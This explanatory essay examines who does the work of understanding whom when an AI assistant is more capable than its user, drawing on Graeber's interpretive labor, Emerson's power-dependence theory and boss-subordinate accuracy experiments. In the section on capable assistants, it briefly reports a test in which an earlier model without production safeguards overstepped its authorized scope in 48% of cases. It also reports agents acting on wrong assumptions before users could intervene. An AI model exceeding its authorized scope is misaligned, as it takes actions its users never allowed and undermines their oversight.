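# Who models whom when an AI assistant is more capable than its user

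## What it means to model someone, and how people instruct language models

Modeling a person means forming beliefs about what that person knows, wants and will do, and then using those beliefs. A waiter models a table of diners when he decides whether to bring the bill. People do something similar with AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which carry out requests typed in ordinary language. The assistant, in turn, has to infer what the user wants from the typed words. According to a familiar claim about human hierarchies, people near the bottom put more effort into understanding those above them than those above put into understanding them. Assistants are an odd case for this claim because they take orders from users they may well outperform at the task.

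Suppose a student pastes an essay into a chat and asks the assistant to make it shorter. It returns a one-paragraph summary. She then asks for a shorter version that keeps all her points, and gets a list of bullet points. On the third try, she tells it to keep the whole essay and "just reduce the entire word count by around 300 words", and gets what she wanted. The quoted wording comes from a real message in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT. The study classifies it as repair, along with other messages students sent after ChatGPT had misread them. Many of these messages begin "no i mean".

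The student did much of the work of understanding, even though it was the assistant that finally got the request right. She used each wrong answer to work out how the assistant had interpreted the word "shorter", then worded her next message to rule that interpretation out. By the third message she was tailoring her messages to this particular assistant, and its job had become much easier.

### Modeling, theory of mind, and seeing a mind

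Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to represent what another agent knows, believes and intends, including where this differs from one's own knowledge or beliefs. Modeling someone means using that capacity. Even a person with a strong theory of mind may not bother to use it, so when a manager misjudges her staff, she may be unable to model them or may just have no reason to try.

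Saying that a computer program models someone, or that someone models it, need not imply that the program has inner experience. An assistant models its user, in the sense that matters for dividing up the work, if evidence about what the user knows or wants changes what it does. For example, it explains a drug's name to a patient but not to a pharmacist. Likewise, a user who expects an assistant to have forgotten yesterday's conversation is modeling it, even if they don't believe it is conscious.

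Treating the assistant as having thoughts or feelings is a separate matter, which psychologists call mind attribution. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play both user and assistant in 23,400 conversations and labeled messages by who ascribed a mental state to whom. About 34% of the simulated users' messages ascribed one to the assistant, and even "What do you think?" counted. This figure is a poor guide to real people because the rates depended heavily on which model played the user. The labeling scheme is more useful because it gives each attribution a direction, from one party to the other. Modeling has a direction too: the user's picture of the assistant can be good while the assistant's picture of the user is bad, or the reverse. Yan and colleagues also draw on the idea of a mutual theory of mind, in which each party revises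 its picture of the other from the other's feedback, as the student did.

### Effort, accuracy and responsibility

"The burden of understanding fell on the student" could mean that she put in the most effort, that she was the one who came to understand the other party, or that she was responsible for preventing the misunderstanding. People easily shift between these meanings, and the essay case shows how they differ.

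Effort is the time and thought one party spends working out the other. People normally share it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied pairs of people talking through a communication task. They proposed a model in which one person describes a thing, and the two then repair, expand or replace the description until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, used "grounding" to mean the process by which partners keep their common ground up to date, with the listener showing the speaker that they are paying attention and trying to understand. The student got no such evidence until a complete wrong answer arrived.

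Effort is also hard to measure. In *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, Davies objected to this line of research because the length of an utterance does not necessarily reflect the effort behind it. Her objection also applies to chat logs. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) treats repeated prompting as a sign that a conversation has stalled, and finds repeats by comparing each message with earlier ones in the same conversation. This method would count the student's retries if their wording was similar enough, but would miss the thinking she did between them.

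Accuracy is how closely one party's picture of the other matches the other. In the essay case, the student put in most of the effort, but the assistant ended up with the accurate picture, at least for this one request. The student found a phrase that worked, but she may not know why it worked. She may have correctly concluded that the assistant does better with a target length, or she may have concluded that it needs to be told three times.

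Experiences like hers are very common. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, sampled in April and May 2026, and found friction, meaning any event that slowed the user's progress toward a goal, in about half of them. Where there was friction, users reworded or retried the request in 22.3% of cases. In about half of cases they repaired the misunderstanding directly, by correcting the assistant or supplying what was missing, and 61.8% of these repairs ended productively. Rewording was followed by unproductive outcomes more often than the other kinds of response, but this doesn't prove that it is the weaker method, because users may reword when the trouble is already bad. The percentages are rough because a language model did the labeling, and the team had refined the model's instructions by checking its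 labels against human labels on only ten conversations for each thing measured.

Responsibility concerns who should have prevented the failure or should answer for it. As a start, Shao and colleagues identified causes, tracing 19.4% of the friction to the user alone and 38.6% to the model alone. The remaining 42.0% resembled the essay case, in which the user made a vague request and the model misread it. But knowing the cause doesn't settle who is to blame. When *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) showed participants scenarios of misbehaving AI, many faulted the human in the story for not understanding the system's limits. One remarked that the person "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed the developer.

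Each view is partly right, because each side's failures contribute to the other's. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's unclear or invented answers lead users to give thin feedback or leave, which deprives the model of information it needs to improve. Who seems to be at fault therefore depends partly on where in the cycle one starts. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs assumed that in human conversation both parties are responsible for making sure each utterance is understood. A program probably can't have obligations to anyone, but the company that built it can. In the essay case, the student made most of the effort and the assistant was more accurate, but much of the responsibility may belong to a developer who never saw the conversation.

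### What the user is giving instructions to

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the program predict huge quantities of existing writing. In a further round of training, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks, say, whether code runs. An assistant therefore has habits that earned high scores in training, and these may not match what the student wants. If graders tended to reward crisp summaries, the assistant might well write one when the student asks for something "shorter".

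Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after releasing it, so the model learned nothing lasting from the student's two failed attempts. She can change the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Besides her message, the prompt contains the earlier turns of the conversation, any files she attached, and usually some standing instructions from the company that runs the product. The assistant can build on her second message when it answers her third only because the software sends the model both.

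When she opens a new conversation, all of that is gone, unless the product has a memory feature, which saves notes about the user and adds them to later prompts. Yan and colleagues built a simple version by giving some of their assistants five facts about the user (one was that Jordan works in payroll for a Columbus hospital), labeled as coming from earlier sessions. They didn't tell the simulated user. Real users can easily end up in the same position, unaware that the assistant has information about them.

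Shao and colleagues found that users typically gave language models vague, high-level goals, and in 41% of conversations asked for the entire result at once. Users worded their requests more precisely when the stakes were higher, and conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

All of this describes chat. An agent is an assistant that takes many steps by itself between user messages, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with incomplete instructions, stresses that an agent's decisions depend on the software around the model, called the harness, as well as on the model itself. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 77 everyday tasks in several harnesses, and its pass rate ranged from 12.99% to 32.47%. A user who has learned how a model behaves in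 one product may therefore not know how it behaves in another.

Misunderstanding a user also does more harm when the assistant is an agent, because it may act on the mistake, for example by booking the wrong flight, before the user can correct it as they would in a chat. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that many participants were unsure how much they needed to tell an agent, or how to express preferences that depend on one another, as when the best flight depends on the number of stops, the time of day and frequent flyer miles. The agents sometimes filled the gaps with wrong assumptions about the user.

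Oversight means that a person checks what an assistant has done and has the power to correct or stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists the ways it fails: users can't tell what the agent is doing, can't easily pause or redirect it, or regain control only after it has taken the consequential step, which they may be unable to undo. Users also have to notice errors to correct them, and many participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* did not notice when Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made errors.

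### Capable assistants that still misread people

Assistants now outperform most of their users on many tasks, and everyone on some. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies, on the usual assumptions, that for many optimization problems no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She got its central claims into usable form by asking OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced them together from all over the text. Six weeks later Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the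 generalized form of that hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, far too many for anyone to read quickly. An assistant's work at this level can be correct and still leave the human nearly all the effort of understanding it.

A system that can do this may still misunderstand what a student means by "shorter". Models have become better at understanding such requests, but progress is uneven. OpenAI claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model. However, the test it describes there checks whether a model stays within its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model running without its production safeguards overstepped in 48% of cases, and Astra overstepped in none. That result is valuable, but a model could achieve it and still summarize an essay that its author wanted trimmed.

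Tests of ordinary work show the gap more directly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular tasks of their research group, Epoch AI, and marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. The best two met 65% of those standards. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. One of them, given many samples of the group's house style, drew a chart with too much information. Hong (2026) tested the next generation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither model reached the employee standard.

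The tasks in EverydayBench come with a list of needs that a reasonable user would have but not state, and Huang and colleagues counted how often agents missed them. For every 100 parts of a finished job, the four high-scoring configurations they analyzed lost marks 16.5 times for a missed need. Faulty research cost them more, at 29.5, so misreading the user is not their main weakness. But the cases are telling. One user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out by the night. The agent noted that the property would have to be legally eligible and never looked up whether the local rules allowed such rentals. In more than half of the misses the agent had come across the relevant point during its work, then left it out of the final files or put it where the user was unlikely to see it. It had the fact and failed to act on the user's need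 for it. (The benchmark's designers decided what users would need, so a particular user might disagree.)

When a model's output disappoints a user, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether the user or the model failed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's newest model to recreate a famously punishing literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests. When he complained, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells, and he gave it more feedback. Each fix took the model only minutes, but Mollick had to point out every problem. Although he writes about using these systems for a living, he could not say whether he and the model had different tastes, he had failed to specify what he wanted, or the model had a weakness.

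The user has the right to give the assistant orders and is often the less capable of the two. Which of them tries to understand the other, which succeeds, and which ought to be responsible for doing it? The answers to the first two questions don't settle the third.

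## The argument that subordinates do most of the modeling

The anthropologist David Graeber (2012) argued in *Dead zones of the imagination* that people with power can get by without understanding their subordinates, and that the subordinates do most of the understanding. He called this work interpretive labor, meaning the constant effort to imagine other people's points of view in order to get along with them. He first made the argument in a 2006 lecture.

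Graeber's mother had suffered a series of strokes, and he needed power of attorney over her bank account to pay her rent and keep her eligible for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with little money. The notary botched the paperwork the first time. The second time, Graeber printed his name where the form asked for a signature and signed where it asked him to print. He was trying so hard to seem sympathetic to the bank's staff, and not to rub in the notary's mistakes, that he did what she told him without reading the line. Most of the officials had no power to bend the rules anyway, so his considerable effort to model them gained him little and made him do the actual task worse.

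### Force as a substitute for understanding

The core of the argument takes up only a few pages, and goes roughly like this:

1. To influence people, one usually has to know something about them, such as what they want and what they would rather avoid.
2. Overwhelming force is an exception. Someone who can badly hurt another person, at little risk, can change what that person does while understanding almost nothing about them.
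3. People who don't have to do interpretive labor generally don't do it.
4. The weaker party has much more to fear from a misunderstanding, and so has to do the work.

Graeber never quite spells out why the work must fall on the weaker party, but his examples make the reason fairly clear. In one, something goes badly wrong in a restaurant kitchen, and the workers all scramble to explain it to their angry boss. He could learn what happened just by listening, but he tells them to shut up, decides that the new guy messed up, and threatens to fire him if it happens again. The workers then have to figure out what really went wrong so they can prevent it. Servants, similarly, tend to know a great deal about their employers' families, while the employers know almost nothing about theirs. American situation comedies of the 1950s were full of jokes, always told by men, about how impossible it was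 to understand women. The women never seemed to find the men mysterious. Many wives of the time had no income of their own, so they needed to understand their husbands.

Some of these illustrations are weak evidence. A sitcom reflects what its writers expected an audience to laugh at, so it is poor evidence of how well real wives understood their husbands. Graeber also describes a writing exercise in which high school students imagine a day as the opposite sex. The girls reportedly write long, detailed essays, while many of the boys refuse to write. His account is secondhand, and the boys who refuse may be unwilling rather than unable to imagine a girl's day.

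Graeber uses "force" to mean mainly what he calls structural violence, which is lasting inequality that ultimately rests on a threat of physical harm. For example, a graduate student who insists on entering a university library without a valid ID will eventually be confronted by armed men. Hardly anyone sees a library as a violent place, but Graeber thinks force does most to relieve people of interpretive labor in settings like this, where it is least visible.

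He makes an important exception for opponents of similar strength, such as two generals with evenly matched armies, who have every reason to try to understand each other. Force removes the need to understand an opponent only when one side has far more of it. When the gap is large enough, the stronger party's ignorance can even add to the weaker party's work. If a master won't hear objections, his slave has to anticipate not only his wishes but also his mistakes, because she can't point them out.

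Graeber also separates knowing another person from sympathizing with them. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that people who imagine others' feelings tend to share them. On Graeber's reading, Smith added that the poor are so consistently miserable that better-off observers blot them out to avoid being overwhelmed. If subordinates do most of the imagining, they should also care more about their superiors than their superiors care about them. Graeber suspects that this lopsided sympathy does more than anything except violence itself to keep unequal relationships going.

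### What servants knew about their employers

The claim about sympathy looks doubtful next to the passage by the critic bell hooks that first inspired Graeber. She wrote that Black Americans have, since slavery, shared with one another a "special" knowledge of white people gained by watching them closely. Domestic servants who worked in white homes brought details back to segregated communities. This knowledge was meant to help people "cope and survive in a white supremacist society". Gaining it didn't require any fondness for white people, since fear can also lead someone to study a person closely.

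In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) describes some warmer relationships, in which Black domestic workers helped raise their employers' children, gave the parents advice, and often became honorary members of the family. But in the accounts she draws on, the workers also took satisfaction in seeing up close that their employers owed their position largely to racism, not to superior intellect or talent. Smith's link between imagination and sympathy probably holds between people who start out on good terms, but it is much less reliable when one of them has grounds for resentment.

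Collins also retells an episode that suggests another reason servants knew so much. The sociologist Judith Rollins worked as a domestic for six months as part of her research. One day, while she ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they didn't seem to notice. Employers who didn't think about a servant didn't hide things from her, so she could learn some of what she knew without special effort. She spent her days in their house, while they had no such view of hers. In 1940 almost 60% of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers, so many women had this view of white households.

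Collins's essay belongs to feminist standpoint theory. Its proponents hold that people's social position shapes what they can know, and that people in subordinate positions can see things about a society that those at the top miss. Collins calls the domestic workers "outsiders within", close enough to observe but never able to belong. She borrows from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that strangers notice patterns that people immersed in a situation find hard to see, and that people tell strangers things they would not tell each other.

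She writes that Black women's standpoint may be unclear to Black women themselves, and that it takes different forms depending on class, region, age and sexual orientation. She sees working it out and stating it as part of the job of Black women intellectuals. Someone in a low position can therefore have both the motive and the opportunity to understand those above and still get them wrong.

Graeber had not read the standpoint theorists when he first framed his argument. A feminist friend pointed out where many of his ideas had come from, and he offers his ignorance as an example of what he was describing, since a male academic could write a whole draft without noticing the source of his ideas. His one complaint about the feminist literature is that it is too generous, because it dwells more on the insights of the oppressed than on the foolishness of their oppressors.

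### Dependence without violence

Graeber traces nearly every inequality back to force, including inequalities in banks and nursing homes, because governments enforce property rights. This makes his argument very general, but it also makes force a poor explanation of who studies whom. Two companies of similar size that trade with each other will each try hard to work out what the other wants, but a company and the woman who cleans its offices will not make equal efforts to understand each other. The same courts and police enforce the rules in both relationships, so the difference must come from something else.

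An obvious candidate is dependence, meaning how much one party stands to lose if the other acts against its interests or misreads it. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on this idea. In his version, A depends on B more the more A wants things that B controls, and less the more easily A can get them elsewhere. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He then proposed that each party's power equals the other's dependence:

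P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub> and P<sub>ba</sub> = D<sub>ab</sub>

Here P<sub>ab</sub> is the power of A over B, and D<sub>ba</sub> is the dependence of B on A. A's advantage is P<sub>ab</sub> − P<sub>ba</sub>. If the cleaner's dependence on the company is 8 on some scale and the company's dependence on her is 2, the company's advantage is 6.

Emerson illustrates this with children. A and B are each other's only playmate, and they take turns. Then C moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B wants to play as much as before, but A can now play with C instead. Although nobody has threatened anyone, Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without any of them understanding why.

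He says only that B will say yes more often, not that B will start to study A. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1993) argued in *Controlling other people* that people without power attend to those who control what happens to them, because they want to predict and influence it. People with power attend less, she said, because they don't need to, because they have too many demands on their attention, and because some of them, who have a strong need to dominate, may not want to. They are therefore more likely to stereotype the people below them, and the stereotypes help them stay in control.

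Together, Emerson and Fiske can account for Graeber's examples without appealing to violence. They can also account for his generals, each of whom could lose an army by misreading the other, and for a case he doesn't discuss, two strangers on a train. Like the generals, the strangers are equals, since neither has power over the other. But neither has much to gain from understanding the other, and they may ride for an hour without thinking about each other. How much people model someone should therefore depend on how much they have at stake, and the gap in modeling between two people should depend on the difference between their stakes.

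This version also separates dependence from authority, the recognized right to give instructions and have them followed. Emerson treats authority as power that a group grants to a role and also limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time, because the rest of the faculty will back the demand. If he tried to make the professor polish his car, they would back the professor. Now suppose that the professor is a star with offers from three other universities. The dean still has the authority, but he needs her more than she needs him, and he is likely to be the one watching for signs that she is unhappy. (An AI assistant's user also has authority, and may or may not be the more dependent party.)

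Some writers attribute the imbalance to what people learn to expect of each other. The philosopher Ellie Anderson (2023), in *Hermeneutic Labor*, argues that in relationships between women and men, women do most of the work of interpretation. They work out and explain their own feelings, read those of partners who may reveal little, and compare the two to settle conflicts. She distinguishes this hermeneutic labor from emotional labor, which is managing feelings in the moment. A nurse does emotional labor when she smiles at an elderly patient's story that she has heard many times. She does hermeneutic labor when she wonders on the ride home whether she could tell him she has heard it without hurting him next time. Anderson thinks that women and men both learn to treat such work as the woman's job. If so, the pattern could persist even in a couple where the woman earns more and could easily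 leave.

There are also limits to how far dependence will push someone into modeling. Emerson lists four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can stop wanting what the stronger one controls, find it elsewhere, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship (typically by granting status), or join with others in the same position, as workers do in a union. A cleaner with an unpredictable boss may do better to look for another job than to study him. The most upward modeling should therefore come from people who can neither leave nor organize, which fits the 1950s wives.

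Some dependent parties are also unable to do interpretive labor. *Interpretive Labor* (2015), a post about Graeber's idea on the blog Aceso Under Glass, says that this labor "flows up the gradient of status or privilege", with a few exceptions such as accents. But in one of the post's own examples, the more powerful party does the work. Parents spend hours guessing whether their baby is crying because it is hungry, needs a fresh diaper or just feels like screaming. The baby depends on them for everything but can do very little to understand them. The parents do the work because they care a great deal about the result and the baby can't explain. In Emerson's terms they depend on the baby too, since they want something (a contented child) that they can't get anywhere else. Graeber's last premise should therefore say that the weaker party does the work if it is able to, and that the stronger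 party also does it if it has enough at stake.

The same blogger counts the effort of making oneself easier to understand as interpretive labor, as when an expert slows down to explain jargon or a programmer adds comments to code. In 2018 the blogger added a correction saying that the post had confused problems that understanding solves, such as a strong accent, with problems that remain even when everyone understands perfectly, such as bullying. The correction also applies to some of Graeber's material. A wife who soothes her husband's ego may have to understand him to do it, but the soothing is a further service. Counting it as modeling makes the imbalance in modeling look larger than it is.

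### Rulers who study the people they rule

Governments employ spies and take censuses, and companies pay for surveys and market research, which suggests that the powerful also need to understand those below them.

Graeber himself provides much of the evidence for this objection. He cites the political scientist David Apter, who observed that coercion and information tend to vary inversely. The more repressive a government is, the less reason people have to tell it anything, so it relies on secret police. Graeber takes this as support for his argument, and it does show that force can cut rulers off from what their subjects know. But a government that pays informers to find out who is plotting against it still needs to understand its subjects, and its use of force has made that harder.

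How much the powerful need to know depends on what they want. To keep someone out of a library, a guard needs to know only whether she has an ID. To tax a village, officials need to know what people own. In the part of rural Madagascar where Graeber did his fieldwork, the archives from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held precise figures for each family's size, land and cattle. The villagers he met were least willing to talk about these things, because they assumed that an outsider from the capital would want to know about them. To suppress a revolt, officials need to know still more. British authorities asked the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard to live among the Nuer, in Sudan, more or less as a spy. They mainly wanted to know about the prophets they believed were leading resistance, but he seems to have carefully avoided finding out about them.

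So the second premise is too strong. People with overwhelming force can do without understanding others when their aims are simple, but force helps much less when they want information, loyalty or good work. The knowledge that rulers gather does tend to be superficial, though. A tax register lists a family's cattle, but not how the family sees the world. Graeber argues that empires, with the possible exception of the Mongols, have generally taken little interest in their subjects' customs, so historians have to rely on travelers from outside. In South Africa in the 1950s, the apartheid government replaced the labor documents that Black workers had to carry with a single booklet, which the workers called the *dompas*, or "stupid pass". It recorded the holder's name, locale, fingerprints, tax status and official rights to live and work in towns, and the police were glad that they no longer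 had to talk to the workers.

The police could now look up any individual and still have no idea what he thought. When deciding where he could live, they treated him as a member of a category. Modeling a category means having beliefs about customers, tenants or bosses in general, while modeling an individual also means having beliefs about how that person differs from others in the same position. The powerful can model categories a great deal while modeling individuals very little.

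The same distinction applies to Graeber's first premise, which holds well for influencing a particular person in a particular way, but less well for influencing a crowd. A shop that halves the price of bread will change what hundreds of people do, without threatening them and without knowing anything about them except that most people like to pay less. Persuading one particular customer to switch to rye takes far more knowledge.

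Emerson's theory suggests why large organizations think about people in categories rather than as individuals. A supermarket depends heavily on its customers as a group but hardly at all on any one of them. It will pay for a survey of shoppers, but nobody there will wonder why one elderly man stopped coming. He may depend on the supermarket much more, because it is the only one within walking distance, and know exactly when it marks down the bread.

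Subordinates also think in categories. The knowledge that hooks describes was largely about white people in general. Servants built it up by watching particular families, and a woman could use it on her first day with an employer she had never met. But she then had good reason to learn how this employer differed from the rest, since she could lose her job over a mistake. Her employer had much less reason to do the same for her. Fiske's claim is about this later correction. She says that the powerless form "complex, potentially nonstereotypic impressions", and by "potentially" she allows that these impressions may still be stereotyped.

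### One manager and eight staff

Many managers would find this account hard to recognize. They spend most of the day dealing with people, explaining decisions and guessing what someone left unsaid, while a programmer on their team may spend most of the day on code. On this view, managers already do most of the interpretive labor.

Both sides can be right. Suppose a manager has eight staff and everyone works a 40-hour week. She spends 24 hours a week working out what other people think and want: 4 on her boss and 20 on her staff, an average of 2.5 hours per staff member. Each of them spends 4 hours a week working out what the manager wants.

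| | Manager | Each member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the week spent on modeling | 60% | 10% |
| Hours spent on each other | 2.5 | 4 |
| Hours across all eight relationships | 20 | 32 |

Modeling takes up most of her job and only a small part of theirs, yet each of them spends more time modeling her than she spends modeling that person. In general, if she splits *M* hours evenly among *n* staff, anyone who spends more than *M*/*n* hours modeling her does more than half of the modeling between the two of them. Here the threshold is two and a half hours, and it would rise only to five if she spent her entire week on her staff.

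The difference in numbers also weakens Graeber's argument, because it can make modeling one-sided even without a difference in power. A lecturer with two hundred students can't know them as well as they know her, even if none of them cares about the grade. In most organizations the person with more power also has more people to keep track of, so it is hard to tell from everyday examples which of the two matters. The loan agent in one of Emerson's examples deals with many home builders who need capital, so he has little time for each of them, and he also has power over them because he can do without any one of them.

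Marriage is a better test because it is one to one. The husband in a 1950s comedy had only one wife to understand, and by Graeber's account he still didn't understand her. If the picture is even roughly accurate, the number of people a superior has to understand can't be the whole explanation. Experiments that pair one boss with one subordinate also remove the difference in numbers.

Hours are also a poor measure of understanding. The manager may learn more in an hour than her staff do, since she has had more practice at reading people, and what she learns from one awkward conversation will help her with the next. Her eight staff probably spend much of their 32 hours learning the same things, such as that she hates long emails, unless they compare notes as the domestic workers did. Being good at understanding others could also lead to power. If companies promote people who are good at it,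 managers will tend to be good at it, whatever power does to them afterwards.

None of this settles who ought to make the effort. A programmer who gets an order that makes no sense to him is usually well advised to work out his manager's reasons instead of sneering at them. A manager whose programmer is stalling is equally well advised to find out whether he knows what the work is for. Giving this advice only to the programmer adds to the imbalance, however much it may help him. The manager can also often solve the problem in less total time. If eight people each spend an hour guessing why she wants a report, they lose eight hours and she loses none. If she explains it in a fifteen-minute meeting, the nine of them lose two and a quarter hours in total, though fifteen minutes of that is hers.

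## What experiments on bosses and subordinates found

In the 1980s the psychologist Sara Snodgrass tested whether subordinates understand their bosses better than their bosses understand them. She put people in pairs in a laboratory and decided at random who would be the boss. Unlike in everyday examples, each boss had only one subordinate to think about, and nobody could have become the boss by being good at reading people.

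Her reasoning, that subordinates need their boss's favor, was close to the argument from dependence. She also wanted to know whether "women's intuition", the supposed knack women have for sensing what others feel, might come from being in subordinate positions. In the experiments she reported in 1985 and 1992, men and women were about equally accurate. The roles made a large difference, but not quite the one she had predicted.

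### Thirteen ratings from six points of view

In the version of her procedure that later researchers copied, the boss interviews the subordinate, and then each of them fills in the same 13 ratings three times. They rate themselves ("I was the dominant one"), then rate their partner, and finally guess how their partner would rate them ("My partner thought I was the dominant one"). Comparing the six sets of ratings gives four accuracy scores.

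| Score | One set of ratings | The set it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's partner accuracy | How she sees the boss | How the boss sees himself |
| Boss's partner accuracy | How he sees the subordinate | How the subordinate sees herself |
| Subordinate's meta-accuracy | How she thinks the boss sees her | How the boss does see her |
| Boss's meta-accuracy | How he thinks the subordinate sees him | How the subordinate does see him |

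Partner accuracy is how well one person's ratings of the other match the other's self-ratings, and meta-accuracy is how well a person knows how the other sees them. Each score is a correlation across the 13 items, so it is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Partner accuracy treats self-ratings as correct. If a subordinate was visibly nervous but rated herself as perfectly comfortable, a boss who noticed her nerves and rated her as nervous would get a lower score.

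Snodgrass found that subordinates were better than bosses at knowing how the other person saw them, while bosses were better at knowing how the other person saw himself or herself.

Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008), in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations*, got the same result with 40 pairs of students who had never met. The boss interviewed the subordinate for a job in the university bookstore to find out whether the applicant had qualities such as being punctual, courteous and hard-working. The subordinate's task was to try to get the job. The boss ended the interview after 10 to 15 minutes, and both then filled in their ratings. Bosses averaged .56 on partner accuracy, compared with .11 for subordinates, while subordinates averaged .55 on meta-accuracy, compared with .19 for bosses. When Boucher and colleagues combined the two kinds of accuracy,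 neither role was significantly more accurate.

Half of the pairs had talked face to face, and the other half had typed to each other from separate rooms. The pairs who typed couldn't see or hear each other, but they were just as accurate. They also saw a larger difference in rank. On a seven-point scale of dominance, the bosses who typed rated themselves 3.21 points higher than their subordinates rated themselves, compared with 1.55 points for the pairs who met in person.

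In the crossed result, the boss knows what the subordinate thinks of herself, and the subordinate knows what the boss thinks of her. Taken at face value, this means that bosses and subordinates have different talents. Oddly, though, both know about opinions of the subordinate, and neither seems to know much about the boss.

### Taking out what everyone knows about the role

Both high scores concern views of the subordinate, and both low scores concern views of the boss. In 2010 David Kenny and three colleagues, two of whom had worked on the bookstore experiment, suspected that this was because people being interviewed are easy to describe, even for someone who knows nothing about them as individuals.

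The average ratings from the 20 face-to-face pairs support this. Subordinates got 3.30 for leading the conversation and 2.73 for learning about the other person, but 5.57 for self-confidence. Anyone who had read the instructions could have guessed that the applicant would do little leading and learn little about the interviewer. The bosses' averages were all fairly high, between 4.37 and 5.55, with no such obvious pattern to guess.

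Snodgrass's scores combine two kinds of accuracy. A boss can score well because he is right about people in the subordinate's role generally, which psychologists call stereotype accuracy, or because he is right about how this particular subordinate differs from the general pattern, which is relational accuracy.

To separate them, Kenny and colleagues took the average for each item across all the pairs, subtracted it from each person's rating, and correlated what was left. In an invented example, there are only four items, and subordinates' ratings of themselves and bosses' ratings of subordinates have the same averages. One of the subordinates is called Ann.

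| | Took the lead | Learned about the other | Enjoyed it | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for subordinates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ann's rating of herself | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Her boss's rating of Ann | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann minus the average | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Her boss's rating minus the average | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Ann's ratings and her boss's correlate at .67, but only because he knew what subordinates are generally like. When the average subordinate's ratings are subtracted, the correlation falls to exactly 0, so he knew nothing about how Ann differed from the others. She took the lead more than other subordinates and enjoyed the interview less, and he noticed neither. He also wrongly thought that she had learned more than most and was less confident.

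This is more or less what happened to the real bosses:

| | Original score | After the subtraction (relational accuracy) | Group averages only (stereotype accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's partner accuracy | .126 | .165 | .175 |
| Boss's partner accuracy | .486 | .035 | .848 |
| Subordinate's meta-accuracy | .546 | .285 | .882 |
| Boss's meta-accuracy | .186 | .166 | .289 |

(The last two columns don't add up to the first. The stereotype column compares the averages of whole groups, in which individual quirks cancel out, so its correlations can be very high.)

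With the general pattern removed, the bosses' partner accuracy fell from .486 to .035, and the subordinates' meta-accuracy fell from .546 to .285. Subordinates now led on both measures, by .12 on meta-accuracy and .13 on partner accuracy, so the crossed result disappeared. Kenny and colleagues concluded that Snodgrass's original hunch had been right.

The subordinates' guesses about how their bosses saw them relied on the general pattern at least as much as the bosses' guesses did, with a stereotype accuracy of .882. Both parties knew what an interviewee is typically like. The subordinates also knew something more specific, though not much, since their best relational score was only .285.

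### How much weight the reanalysis can bear

Twenty pairs is a very small sample, and the difference between the roles was only narrowly statistically significant. If the true difference were as large as the one Kenny and colleagues observed, another experiment with 20 pairs would find a significant difference only a little more than half the time. The true difference may also be smaller, because small experiments that find a significant difference often overestimate it.

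The article's text gives average relational accuracies of .264 for subordinates and .126 for bosses, but the figures in its table average .225 and .101. The averages in the text are probably on a different scale, because Kenny and colleagues converted the correlations before running their significance test, using a standard formula that stretches the larger ones. On both sets of averages, subordinates were roughly twice as accurate as bosses.

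Some psychologists, including David Funder, would object to the subtraction itself. They would argue that knowing what people in a role are generally like helps predict what a particular person in it will be like, so it should count as real accuracy. For many purposes this is right. A boss who expects job applicants to be eager to please will treat most of them sensibly. But the claim about hierarchies is that subordinates come to understand the particular person they depend on, and a score that a stranger could get by reading the instructions is poor evidence for that.

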